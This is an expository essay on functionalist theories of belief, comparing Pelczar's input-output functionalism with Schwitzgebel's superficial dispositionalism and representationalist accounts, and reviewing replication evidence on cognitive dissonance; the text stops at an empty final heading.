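# Functionalism about belief: are mental states surface features or deep features of a brain?

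## What does functionalism say a belief is?

Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays: what tends to cause it, what it tends to cause, and how it combines with the subject's other states to produce behaviour. On this view, the state could consist of neurons or silicon, so long as it played that role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, which calls this the most widely accepted theory of mental states, explains it by comparing mental states to mousetraps and contrasting them with diamonds. Anything that catches or kills mice is a mousetrap, whether it works by a spring, glue or poison. A diamond, however, has to be carbon in a particular lattice, so a stone of some other composition would not be a diamond even if it were just as hard and clear.

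In philosophy, a belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as that it will snow tomorrow. If one person believes that it will snow and another wants it to, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. If one person believes that it will snow and another believes that it will rain, they have the same attitude to different propositions. So a theory of belief has to explain both what makes a state a belief and what makes it the belief that it will snow.

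### Behaviourism and the identity theory

Functionalists were trying to improve on two older theories. One was logical behaviourism, held by Gilbert Ryle among others, which says that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. The theory refers to dispositions because something can be intelligent without ever getting the chance to show it, as Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. Part of its appeal was that people can observe each other's behaviour, which explains how they learn mental words and apply them to one another.

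Behaviourists have trouble defining beliefs by behaviour because no belief produces any particular behaviour by itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. A behaviourist can say that people who believe it will rain take umbrellas "other things being equal". But Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, objects that this phrase can only be spelled out by mentioning more beliefs and desires, so the translation into pure behaviour is never complete. For example, someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for the one on offer only if she doesn't think it is a tube of axle grease and doesn't care more about losing weight.

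Hilary Putnam added the case of perfect actors, people who are in pain but whom a law of nature gives exactly the behavioural dispositions of people who are not. If such people are possible, pain cannot be a behavioural disposition. A behaviourist could deny that they are possible, so the case persuades only those who already find it coherent. Another objection concerns Ryle's view that brittleness does not cause a glass to break, and that calling the glass brittle just means that it breaks easily. If beliefs are like that, believing that it is raining never causes anyone to fetch an umbrella, which is hard to accept.

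Identity theorists restored mental states as causes of behavior by taking each type of mental state to be a type of brain state. J. J. C. Smart said in a 1959 paper, excerpted by the MIT Open Learning Library, that a sensation is a brain process in the way that lightning is an electric discharge. He meant "is" in the sense of strict identity, as in "7 is the smallest prime greater than 5."

The identity theory is too narrow. Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* that an identity theorist must find one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. The theorist must also find such a state for every other psychological condition. A dog and an octopus can both be hungry, and if the physical state behind hunger differs between them, that one case is enough to refute the identity theory. Functionalism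 allows for such differences because it can define hunger as whatever state arises from lack of food and makes the animal look for some. Philosophers call this feature of mental states multiple realizability, meaning that physically different states can play the same role.

Putnam thought it very unlikely that evolution had arrived at a single physical state for hunger, but he did not claim to have ruled it out. He noted that octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so something similar might conceivably have happened with hunger. His argument rests on a reasonable guess about biology, and it gets stronger if one also counts creatures that could exist but don't.

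### Defining a state by its role

Functionalists say that beliefs cause behaviour only together with desires, and desires only together with beliefs, which looks circular. The standard solution comes from Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), which builds on a technique of the logician Frank Ramsey.

Lewis introduces the idea with a story about a detective, who tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's account, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but by the end they know what the names mean, because the story has laid out three roles. When it turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, it follows that they are X, Y and Z. Lewis proposes that words like "belief" get their meaning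 in the same way, from the roles laid out by everyday psychology.

A toy theory of three sentences shows the procedure:

1. Rain falling before a person's open eyes causes the belief that it is raining.
2. A chill on the skin causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together cause the person to pick up an umbrella.

Now put a variable in place of each mental term and say that something answers to the variables. The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence:

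> There are states x and y such that rain before a person's open eyes causes x, a chill on the skin causes y, and x and y together cause the person to pick up an umbrella.

Abbreviate everything after "such that" as T(x, y). The definition of the belief is then:

> A person believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and the person is in x].

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The sentence still contains terms for rain, eyes, skin and umbrellas, and the word "cause", but it no longer contains the words "belief" and "desire". The definition is no longer circular, because it introduces both states at once. According to the sentence, the states still exist and have effects. Gene is no longer a problem either, because he is in x but not in y, so the theory gives no reason to expect him to use an umbrella.

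The variables x and y play the same role in the third sentence, so only the first two, which describe what causes each state, distinguish the belief from the desire. A theory this short is also too easy to satisfy, since a rig with a rain sensor, a thermometer and a mechanical arm would satisfy it. Functionalists are counting on the full theory to have so many clauses that nothing satisfies it by accident.

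Lewis added the requirement that only one set of states fit the story, because "the occupant" of a role refers to nothing if the role has two occupants. He also allowed the story to contain some errors. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, he has still identified the culprits. In the same way, what people commonly think about the mind can identify mental states if most of it is true.

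There are far too many beliefs for a theory to have a separate clause for each. Lewis instead proposes a single state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The clauses can then be general: for any action and any proposition, a person who wants the proposition to be true, and believes that the action would make it true, tends to perform the action.

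Functionalists also need to explain what ties a belief to one proposition rather than another. One answer, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the causal links among a person's states mirror the logical and evidential links among propositions. The belief that it will snow is the one that evidence of snow produces and that leads to the belief that it will be cold. This cannot be the full account if, as Putnam later argued, the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. On a planet whose rivers held a liquid that looked like water but had a different chemistry, someone could match an Earth dweller in every inner respect and still, on Putnam's view, have no beliefs about water. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, responds by restricting functionalism to "narrow" states, which depend only on conditions within the person.

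Block also describes a drinks machine that shows how little such definitions specify. A Coke costs ten cents. In its first state, the machine gives a Coke for a dime, but for a nickel it only moves to the second state. In the second state, it gives a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state. The two states could be positions of a gear or charges in a circuit, because they are defined only by how they connect to coins, drinks and each other. An engineer could build a second machine with a spare copy of the first state, to which it returns after giving change. Customers could not tell the two machines apart, though their inner organisation differs. Functionalists disagree about whether a difference of that general kind, in a system complicated enough to have beliefs, could ever determine whether it has them.

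### Which theory supplies the roles

The method works on any psychological theory, so a functionalist has to choose one. Analytic functionalists take the roles from common knowledge. Lewis said to collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. On this view, the definitions give the meanings of mental words. Lewis acknowledged that this was an untested working hypothesis. His only evidence was that the platitudes sound true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible.

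Psychofunctionalists take the roles from scientific psychology. They can include states that have no everyday name, such as the decay of a memory trace, and can drop everyday categories that turn out to have no scientific basis. Block explains that an analytic functionalist must also describe inputs and outputs in terms any observer could use, like the rain and the umbrella above, while a psychofunctionalist may describe them as signals in input and output neurons.

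Common knowledge about the mind contains little detail, so a theory based on it may fit things without minds. Block's example is the economy of Bolivia, and he calls this fault liberalism. Psychofunctionalists risk the opposite fault, chauvinism, which is denying minds to things that have them. If the science describes human psychology in fine detail, a Martian who reasons a little differently will not count as having beliefs. Some psychofunctionalists accept this and reply that only creatures with a similar psychology should count as sharing mental states.

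### Beliefs and experiences

Block thinks it would be easy to build a machine that fits a simple theory of pain. The machine would need artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles, a recording of "ouch" and two inner states with the right causes and effects, but it would not feel pain. Adding clauses to the theory might help, but many philosophers doubt that any number of them would be enough to make the machine feel pain. This doubt is much stronger about pain than about belief.

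In this literature, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Pelczar's 2026 preprint, *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, uses zombies to distinguish two kinds of mental properties. Cognitive properties are those a person would share with a zombie twin, such as believing that there is a tiger nearby, wanting not to be eaten by it, and being intelligent. Phenomenal properties are those the person has and the twin lacks, such as the way a toothache feels. Pelczar adds that if zombies are possible, there is a clear sense in which some would be cleverer than others, and some but not others would believe that the Earth is flat.

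This test is useful but not neutral. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, hold that beliefs and thoughts have an experiential character of their own. Anyone who thinks that believing requires experience will say that the zombie twin only behaves as though it has beliefs, and that the test therefore misclassifies belief. The zombie helps explain what "cognitive" means here, but it is a poor argument that belief is cognitive in that sense.

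### The role and what fills it

Suppose neuroscientists find the pattern of neural activity that plays the role of the belief that it is raining in humans, and call it N. Realizer functionalists say the belief is N. Lewis argued that this follows logically, because the belief is by definition whatever occupies the role, and N occupies it. In an octopus, a different state might occupy the role, and the belief would then be that state. Role functionalists identify the belief with the condition of having some state or other that plays the role, a condition that humans and octopuses can share.

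Realizer functionalists can more easily explain how beliefs cause behavior. If the laws governing neurons fully explain why a hand closes on an umbrella, N clearly helped cause the movement, and it is less clear what the condition of having some state or other with the right causal role contributes. But realizer functionalists have more trouble explaining what a believing human and a believing octopus have in common. Block argues that they must give the same answer as their opponents, which is the role. He compares the statement that the winning number is 37, which may be true of this week's lottery but doesn't explain what makes a number a winning one. He also reports that Lewis agreed, holding that pain is a brain state but *having pain* is the property of being in some state with the right causal role.

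So two subjects can share a property without sharing the state that gives it to them, and for belief the property is usually what matters. Believing that voles are mammals is a property of a person. A brain state gives the person that property, but another subject might have the same property through a quite different state. Pelczar's example is a robot whose artificial brain turns inputs into outputs just as a particular human brain does, but with different internal wiring. Philosophers who think the wiring is irrelevant will say that the robot believes that voles are mammals if the human does. They can say this even if they also hold that the state giving the human this belief is a state of the whole brain, wiring included, and that the robot has no such state.

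## Where does the surface of a mind end and its depth begin?

Philosophers who say Pelczar's robot believes that voles are mammals think only the surface of its artificial brain matters, while their opponents think deeper features matter too. "Surface" has two meanings in this debate. For Pelczar, the surface is part of the brain, so in a human being it lies inside the skull. For Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, the surface is what people can readily observe about a whole person, including what that person experiences. A theory of belief can therefore concern only the surface in one sense but deep features in the other.

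### The edge of the brain

Pelczar distinguishes a person's brain from their body by their roles. The brain is the part that governs the body and explains its behaviour, and the body is the part whose changes give other people their usual evidence about the person's mind. The body is therefore the brain's immediate environment, and the room or street is the body's environment.

The brain's input surface consists of the parts that things outside the brain affect directly. In humans these are sensory neurons, by which Pelczar means the neurons in the brain that receive signals from the eyes, ears, skin and so on. The output surface consists of the parts that directly affect things outside the brain, which in humans are motor neurons. The two surfaces together are the operational surface, and everything between them is the internal wiring. In an artificial neural network, which consists of simple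 units arranged in layers, the input layer is the input surface, the output layer is the output surface, and the hidden layers between them are the internal wiring.

Taken literally, this definition would put the whole brain on the surface, since even Pluto exerts a slight gravitational pull on every brain cell. Pelczar therefore counts only influences that depend on the affected part belonging to a brain. He also allows that a brain could have an operational surface without a body, just as a radio could have an antenna with no signals to receive.

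A brain's input-output (I/O) properties are those it has because of the states of its operational surface at various times and the way its output surface depends on its input surface. One example is that a certain pattern in the sensory neurons would lead to a certain pattern in the motor neurons a moment later. Interstitial properties are properties of the internal wiring, such as the route a signal takes from one surface to the other.

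In a human brain, input is hard to separate from everything else because the sensory neurons also receive signals from deeper in the brain. For Pelczar, the input is only what outside influences contribute to the state of these neurons. He compares this state to the shape of dough under someone's thumb, which depends on both how hard the thumb presses and how much the dough resists. To work out the outside contribution from the neurons' total state, someone would also have to know what signals the rest of the brain was sending. So scientists would have to know something about a brain's wiring to discover its I/O properties. Beliefs could still be I/O properties, but those properties would be less accessible than the word "surface" suggests.

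### What people can observe

The other sense of "surface" comes from Georges Rey, a critic of superficial theories. Functionalists can disagree about which other mental states a definition of belief may mention. *When Is a Theory Superficial?* (Pober and Schwitzgebel, 2025) explains that Rey used the term "superficial functionalism" for theories that mention only behaviour, thought, experience and states similar to the one they define. Such a theory could mention desires in its definition of belief, for example, but not a hidden mechanism for storing information.

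Rey introduced the label "superficialism" in the 1990s, in a debate with Daniel Dennett. He was describing a position he opposed, since he defended Jerry Fodor's view that the mind works through internal representations (Rey 1997). Dennett accepted the label in *Get Real* (1994) for his own view, on which some everyday questions about the mind have no hidden fact to settle them.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, a chapter published in 2013, defines superficial and deep accounts of a property relative to a class of surface phenomena. An account is superficial if it identifies having the property simply with patterns in those phenomena, and deep if it identifies having the property with something else, which presumably explains or causes the patterns.

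For example, a superficial account might say that being a cat means having four legs and fur, chasing small animals and so on. A deep account might require a certain evolutionary history. If a perfect copy of a cat formed by chance from loose matter, it would be a cat on the superficial account but not on the deep one.

People can draw the line between surface and depth in different places. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, notes that if the surface is just how something looks and acts, a robot that looks and acts enough like a cat is a cat. If the surface also includes internal organs, the robot is not a cat, but a copy with the right organs is one, whatever its DNA.

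Schwitzgebel counts three kinds of disposition as surface features of belief. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so (a behavioural disposition), to feel revolted on seeing a pair (a phenomenal one), and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them (a cognitive one). He excludes neural states and low-level functional architecture. He thinks Lewis's method of replacing mental terms with variables could eliminate the terms for cognitive dispositions, which might otherwise seem to bring hidden states back in. The definition would then refer only to behaviour and experience, with variables for the states that connect them.

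It is odd to count experience as a surface feature, since nobody can observe anyone else's. People can usually observe their own, and Pober and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that they may use "observable" differently from philosophers of science. The difficulty is greater with machines, because nobody can readily observe whether a robot has experiences. On this definition, people might therefore not know which surface features a robot has. Schwitzgebel remarks that insisting on consciousness may soon look "not superficial enough".

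### Poison, genes and DNA

The 2013 definition contrasts surface patterns with whatever lies behind them. Moore's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) likewise describes a deep account as one that identifies having a belief with having some feature that causes the surface patterns. Pober and Schwitzgebel found that drawing the line this way gives the wrong result for poison.

A poison is, roughly, anything that harms people biologically when they ingest it. Saying that someone died of poison rules out hypothermia, but it is much less informative than saying that they swallowed cyanide. Chemists define cyanide by its structure and can explain in detail how something with that structure affects the body. A theory of health that mentioned only poisons and medicines would therefore be superficial. But the 2013 definition does not count it as superficial, because a poison causes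 death and is not merely part of a pattern that includes death.

This was a problem because beliefs might be causes too. Ryle denied that dispositions are causes, but the philosopher David Armstrong identified fragility with the microscopic structure that causes a glass to break when something strikes it. In 2002 Schwitzgebel had said he was willing to accept a view like Armstrong's. If the dispositions that make up a belief cause behaviour, Schwitzgebel's own theory of belief is not superficial by the 2013 definition.

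On the revised definition, a theory of a property is superficial if readily observed facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has the property. "Determine" means that having the property consists in those facts, not just that the two always go together. Suppose that everyone who acted, thought and felt as though it was raining also had a certain neural pattern, and nobody else did. A theorist who said that believing it's raining consists in having that pattern would agree with Schwitzgebel about who has the belief, but their theory would still be deep.

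Being a poison counts as a surface feature. A substance is a poison because it harms people who ingest it, and researchers can discover this harm without knowing the substance's chemistry. Similarly, a superficialist can say that a belief causes behaviour, as long as their theory does not require the cause to have any particular hidden structure.

Since both superficial and deep theories can now refer to causes, Pober and Schwitzgebel distinguish them by how much explanatory content a theory gives those causes. A cause has minimal explanatory content if it explains only what theorists introduced it to explain, and excess explanatory content if it also leads to further predictions, which could turn out to be false.

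One example comes from the history of genetics. In Mendelian genetics, an allele was whatever caused a difference in a trait, such as having blood type A instead of B. Geneticists could use alleles to explain inheritance without knowing how alleles worked. Once biologists worked out the structure of DNA, they could use it to explain how genes carry information and to make many new predictions.

Depth also comes in degrees. In the early twentieth century, scientists knew that chromosomes carry genes, but thought that chromosomes consisted of protein. Their theory was deeper than Mendel's because it led to predictions about chromosomes, but it led to far fewer predictions than the theory of DNA. Pober and Schwitzgebel tentatively call the chromosome theory "formally deep". They call a theory "substantively deep" if it explains more fully how genes, or beliefs, get their properties.

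For the distinction between minimal and excess content to work, excess content has to mean predictions about something other than what the theory was meant to explain, such as what a microscope or a chemical test would show. It can't mean any prediction that could have been false, because Mendel's theory also made such predictions about the visible traits it was meant to explain. For example, it predicted the proportions in which traits would appear in crosses that nobody had yet made.

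A theory of belief with minimal content might define the belief that it is raining as whatever state makes people act, think and feel as though it is raining. A theory with excess content might include the further claim that this state is a sentence-like representation stored in memory. That theory would explain more if true, but it could be false. In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2020) compares theories with excess content to early astronomers' claims that the planets ride on crystalline spheres or in vortices. He thinks it is too early to build any such theory into the definition of belief.

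### Two controllers

An example shows how the two senses of "surface" differ. A small robot has a motor and two light sensors, one on the left and one on the right. Its controller has two input units, each of which switches on when light reaches its sensor, and an output unit, which runs the motor. Two hidden units sit between the inputs and the output.

An engineer can connect these units in different ways. In controller A, one hidden unit switches on when at least one input unit is on, and the other switches on only when both are. Its output unit is on when the "at least one" unit is on and the "both" unit is off. In controller B, one hidden unit switches on when only the left input unit is on, and the other when only the right one is. Its output unit is on when either hidden unit is on.

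| Light reaches | A: "at least one" | A: "both" | B: "left only" | B: "right only" | Output unit (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither sensor | off | off | off | off | off |
| left sensor | on | off | on | off | on |
| right sensor | on | off | off | on | on |
| both sensors | on | on | off | off | off |

Controllers A and B always give the same output for the same input. But A's hidden units are in the same state whether the light comes from the left or the right, while B's are in a different state for each side. This difference is deep for Pelczar because it is in interstitial properties, and for Schwitzgebel because it concerns the robot's internal architecture.

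Pelczar and Schwitzgebel would classify other facts about the robot differently. How the output unit depends on the input units is an I/O property, so Pelczar would put it on the surface, but Schwitzgebel would call it deep because it is a fact about the states of the robot's brain. Schwitzgebel would put the robot's movements on the surface because anyone can see them, but for Pelczar they belong to the body, not to the operational surface of the brain. These controllers are far too simple to have experiences. If a robot with a more complex controller had experiences, Schwitzgebel would put them on the surface, but Pelczar would not count them among the robot's I/O properties, because he thinks experiences depend on I/O properties without being identical to them.

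The engineer can also change the robot's behaviour without changing its controller, by reversing the connection to the motor so that the motor runs only when the output unit is off. The robot then moves when light reaches both sensors or neither, instead of just one, but its controller has the same I/O properties as before.

Pelczar's own theory is therefore a surface theory in his sense and a deep theory in Schwitzgebel's. It identifies believing something with having certain I/O properties. In a human being, those are properties of neurons, which other people cannot readily observe.

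### Four views of what a mind requires

Pelczar arranges theories of mind on a spectrum by how much they require of a machine before it counts as having a humanlike mind. Behaviourists require the least, only that the machine's body have the same behavioural dispositions as a human body. Input/output (I/O) functionalists require an artificial brain with the right I/O properties. Mainstream functionalists also require the right "global functional organization", meaning the detailed pattern of processing throughout the brain, including its internal wiring. Organicists require a biological organism, so for them even an artificial brain that copied every computation in a human brain would not be enough.

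Pelczar defines the two intermediate views. According to I/O functionalism, it is at least a matter of natural law that any two systems with the same I/O properties have the same mental properties, if they have any. Systems with similar I/O properties also have correspondingly similar mental properties. Mainstream functionalists make the same two claims about global functional organization instead of I/O properties. They add that the laws of nature allow a system without a mind to have the same I/O properties as a system with one.

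The real disagreement between the two sides is about this addition. A brain's I/O properties are part of its global functional organization, so two brains with the same organization also have the same I/O properties. I/O functionalists can therefore agree that two such brains have the same mental properties. But they deny that a difference in wiring alone could leave one system with a mind and the other without.

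The two statements do not cover every possibility. Someone might think that differences in wiring can change what a system believes, but that anything with human I/O properties has a mind of some kind. They would reject I/O functionalism, because they think systems with the same I/O properties could have different beliefs. They would also reject mainstream functionalism as Pelczar states it, because they think no system with human I/O properties could be mindless.

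Suppose engineers built two electronic brains that differed in their wiring, as A and B do, but were each complex enough to make a robot behave just like a human. Behaviourists would say both robots had minds. I/O functionalists would say the same if the brains had human I/O properties. Mainstream functionalists would say one robot might have a mind and the other might not. Organicists would say neither robot had a mind.

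It is not always clear where someone belongs on this spectrum. Pelczar's example of a behaviourist is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said he decides what is a person by talking to it. But his statement is about evidence, and someone could accept it without thinking that a mind consists in behavioural dispositions.

Pelczar presents Block as the organicist. Block replied to Lemoine that it would be foolish to treat the electrochemical signalling in brains as unimportant, which is a weaker claim than that only organisms can have minds. Pelczar cites *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) as Block's latest defence of organicism. Even if the answer to the title's question is yes, some machines might have beliefs without being conscious.

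Pelczar counts Lewis and Armstrong as I/O functionalists, although he acknowledges that Armstrong never explicitly identified mental properties with I/O properties. Pober and Schwitzgebel consider Armstrong and the Lewis of 1966 plausible examples of superficial functionalists, but are less sure about the Lewis of 1980. By then Lewis held that a person's mental state depends on what their brain state normally does in other members of the same population. Pober and Schwitzgebel are probably less sure because, on this view, a person's own behaviour and experience no longer settle which mental state they are in.

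Pelczar also lists Putnam, David Chalmers and Schwitzgebel as mainstream functionalists, but he includes Schwitzgebel only for his views on consciousness. Schwitzgebel can consistently hold those views and be a superficialist about belief. However, he thinks that something without conscious experience is at best a borderline case of a believer. If the wiring of a robot's brain affects whether the robot is conscious, it also affects whether the robot fully believes anything. Two robots with the same I/O properties could then differ in what they believe, which I/O functionalists say is impossible.

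## Is a belief a pattern in what someone does and feels, or a stored structure behind it?

Schwitzgebel thinks that what people believe depends on how they tend to act, feel and reason, while representationalists think it depends on what people's minds store. For representationalists, a person believes that voles are mammals if they have an internal representation with that content and their mind uses it in the right way, for example as a premise in reasoning. They think this representation explains why the person acts, feels and reasons as they do. In a human it would be part of the brain's internal wiring, so representationalists also disagree with Pelczar, who thinks a brain's input-output properties settle what its owner believes.

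### Liberal dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel calls his theory liberal dispositionalism because it includes more than behavioural dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to fit, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people associate with that belief. He calls this pattern the belief's dispositional stereotype.

Nobody could write out the whole pattern, because what a believer will do depends on the circumstances. Someone who hates plaid dungarees might say nothing when a sensitive friend turns up in a new pair, and might wear a pair to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel counts her disposition to do this as part of the belief, and he thinks anyone who understands the belief could go on adding examples. The dispositions have to be robust, meaning she has them across a wide range of situations. If they are, it doesn't matter what brain states she is in, or even whether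 she has a brain.

Schwitzgebel defends the theory partly by appealing to intuitions about an alien who sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. The alien recoils and exclaims that they are hideous. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. It has the feelings and draws the inferences of a human who finds them hideous, but its internal architecture is as different from a human's as it could be. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He expects them to say that a being with a very human architecture lacks this belief if it has no tendency to avoid dungarees, criticise them or dislike the sight of them.

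He expects people to be less sure what someone believes when that person's behaviour and experience don't match. A paralysed person who has the right feelings probably still has the belief, because paralysis explains the lack of behaviour. But if someone condemns dungarees at every opportunity and, on seeing a pair, experiences only the sound of a trumpet, most people would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous.

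A representationalist could agree with Schwitzgebel about the alien. To behave as it does, the alien must keep track of what dungarees look like and who has been wearing them, and it is hard to see how it could do this without storing information in some form. So the example counts against theories on which believers must store information as humans do. It would count against representationalism in general only if the alien stored no representations at all, and it is much less clear that such a creature could have all those dispositions.

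Schwitzgebel also argues from what people use the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different deep architecture. Someone might insist that Jordan only "schmelieves" this. People would then want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. They would use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture they don't know, and for nearly every ordinary purpose, since they care about what their friends will do and feel. Schwitzgebel concludes that the third word would mean what people meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

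This shows that people need a word for the shared pattern, but not that "believe" is that word. Doctors need the word "fever" for what patients with many different infections have in common, even before they know which infection a patient has, but it doesn't follow that "malaria" means fever. Schwitzgebel's phrase "or should have meant" suggests that he is partly recommending a way to use "believe".

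Schwitzgebel's third defence compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in extraverts' brains makes them outgoing, and it would be interesting to find out what it is. But anyone disposed to act, feel and think in the same ways would be just as extraverted, whatever their brain was like. He thinks the same is true of believing that your children's happiness matters more than their grades. He also uses the comparison to answer the charge that his theory is unscientific, since psychologists can study personality scientifically without defining traits by their neural causes.

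### Cases in between

Schwitzgebel's main argument against representationalism concerns people who seem neither to have a belief nor to lack it. Moore and George Botterill retell several of his cases. In one, a commuter called Ben gets an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and plans another route. The next morning, he sets off towards the bridge as usual.

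It is hard to say whether Ben believes, as he drives, that the bridge is closed. He isn't taking a chance on its being open, so it would be wrong to say he is just not very confident. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. Ben partly fits the pattern for believing the bridge is closed and partly fits the pattern for believing it is open, and once we have described all his dispositions, there is nothing more to find out. Representationalists often say that a person with a belief has a sentence in their "belief box". Schwitzgebel objects that the sentence is either in the box or not, so they have to give a yes-or-no answer about Ben.

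Moore and Botterill reply that a mind can store information without always being able to use it. Perhaps Ben has stored the news about the bridge but is too sleepy to retrieve it, and drives by habit. They contrast him with someone gradually forgetting an old friend's name, who at first can recall it with effort but years later can only pick it out of a list. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend this view in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has conflicting beliefs that affect him in different settings. They object that a dispositionalist must describe all these people the same way, as partly fitting a pattern.

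That is a little unfair, because the three people have different dispositions. Ben would remember the closure if his wife phoned to ask about it, while the person who has forgotten the name might need to see a list. A dispositionalist can report these differences. Representationalists can also explain them, and might use the explanation to predict what sort of reminder would help.

Moore and Botterill also deny that representationalists have to give yes-or-no answers. On their view, having a belief requires a representation with the right sort of influence on what a person does, thinks and feels, and no general rule determines how much influence is enough. This avoids the difficulty but brings their view closer to Schwitzgebel's. If Ben can have a representation of the closed bridge without clearly believing that the bridge is closed, then the extent of the representation's influence on him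 makes his case unclear. Moore and Botterill still disagree with Schwitzgebel about whether a believer needs a representation at all.

### What representations might explain

Fodor used the image of boxes to explain how people can have different attitudes to the same proposition. According to Fodor, a person can use the same representation in different ways, and the belief box and the desire box stand for two of these uses. The metaphor doesn't require the brain to keep all its beliefs in one place.

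He also thought that representations have parts, as sentences do. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. This makes sense if thinkers build both thoughts from the same parts, but it is hard to see what the parts of a disposition would be. Representationalists use a similar idea to explain how someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did. The person has two representations of one man and doesn't know that both are of him. A dispositionalist can say that the person would answer questions about "Twain" and "Clemens" differently, but this only describes the difference that needs explaining.

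Not all representations have to be like sentences. Moore and Botterill point out that people know what their friends look like and what coffee smells like, and usually can't put much of this into words. A taxi driver's knowledge of a city may be more like a map. If beliefs can take these forms, animals and young children can have them without anything like a language.

Representationalists also argue that a disposition needs a trigger. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and similarly, a disposition to take an umbrella has no effect until something happens in the person's mind. They say the trigger is a stored representation becoming active. If a dispositionalist agrees, representationalists ask why the representation isn't the belief.

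Schwitzgebel can argue that being a believer consists only in having certain dispositions, even if stored representations cause everything a believer does. Being a poison likewise consists in having certain effects, whatever chemistry causes them. Representationalists reply that scientists usually identify a thing with whatever best explains its behaviour, as they identified water with H2O. So the two sides could agree about what is happening in someone's brain and still disagree about whether a belief is a set of dispositions or the structure that causes them.

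### The experiments

Representationalists can make belief look more like water by showing that it obeys laws nobody would guess from everyday talk. Their main examples come from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. According to the theory, people get rid of the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change, often without noticing.

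In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on boring tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among students paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie, with 20 students in each group. Representationalists explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1, who thought of themselves as decent people, came to believe that the tasks had been fun and that they had not lied.

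The largest later test of this kind of effect did not support that explanation. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of the experiment, without the payments, on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters had stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one with less choice. People who feel free to refuse should feel more dissonance and change their opinions more, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Both groups ended up with different opinions from people who had written about something neutral. Writing the essay may have changed their minds simply by making them think of arguments.

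In another experiment, first done by Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, such as household appliances or records, and then choose between two they rated about equally. When they judge the items again, they usually place the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that patients with amnesia changed their rankings as much as other people did. Representationalists take this as evidence that stored attitudes can change through a process the person is unaware of.

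In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the rankings could shift in this way even if nobody's preferences changed, because rankings are imprecise. Someone who slightly prefers one record to another may happen to rank them next to each other, but will probably choose the one they prefer, and will probably rank it higher the second time. Experiments that correct for this problem have still found that choosing has a modest effect. The amnesia study came before this criticism, so its results are harder to interpret.

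Representationalists have also claimed that when people hold a belief very strongly, evidence against it strengthens the belief. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested this in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) by giving more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 political issues. They found no correction that made people more convinced of the original error. Members of a cult might still react differently, since they have more to lose by changing their minds than someone who is wrong about a statistic.

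A much more reliable finding is semantic priming, in which seeing one word makes it easier to recognise a related one. In a 1971 experiment, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people pairs of letter strings and asked whether both were words. People answered about 85 milliseconds faster for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones. Many later studies found the same effect, including one with 768 participants at four universities. Priming is good evidence that the mind stores words or concepts in connected form. But connecting "doctor" with "nurse" is not the same as believing anything about doctors and nurses.

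The findings about belief have not held up as well as the best-supported of these findings, which is not specifically about belief. Even if psychologists established laws of dissonance, a dispositionalist could add them to the pattern. Believing that you are honest would then include a disposition to find excuses for your lies. Representationalists would still have a better chance of explaining why people have that disposition, but they would need evidence about the mechanism, and people's ratings of boring tasks provide little.

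### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

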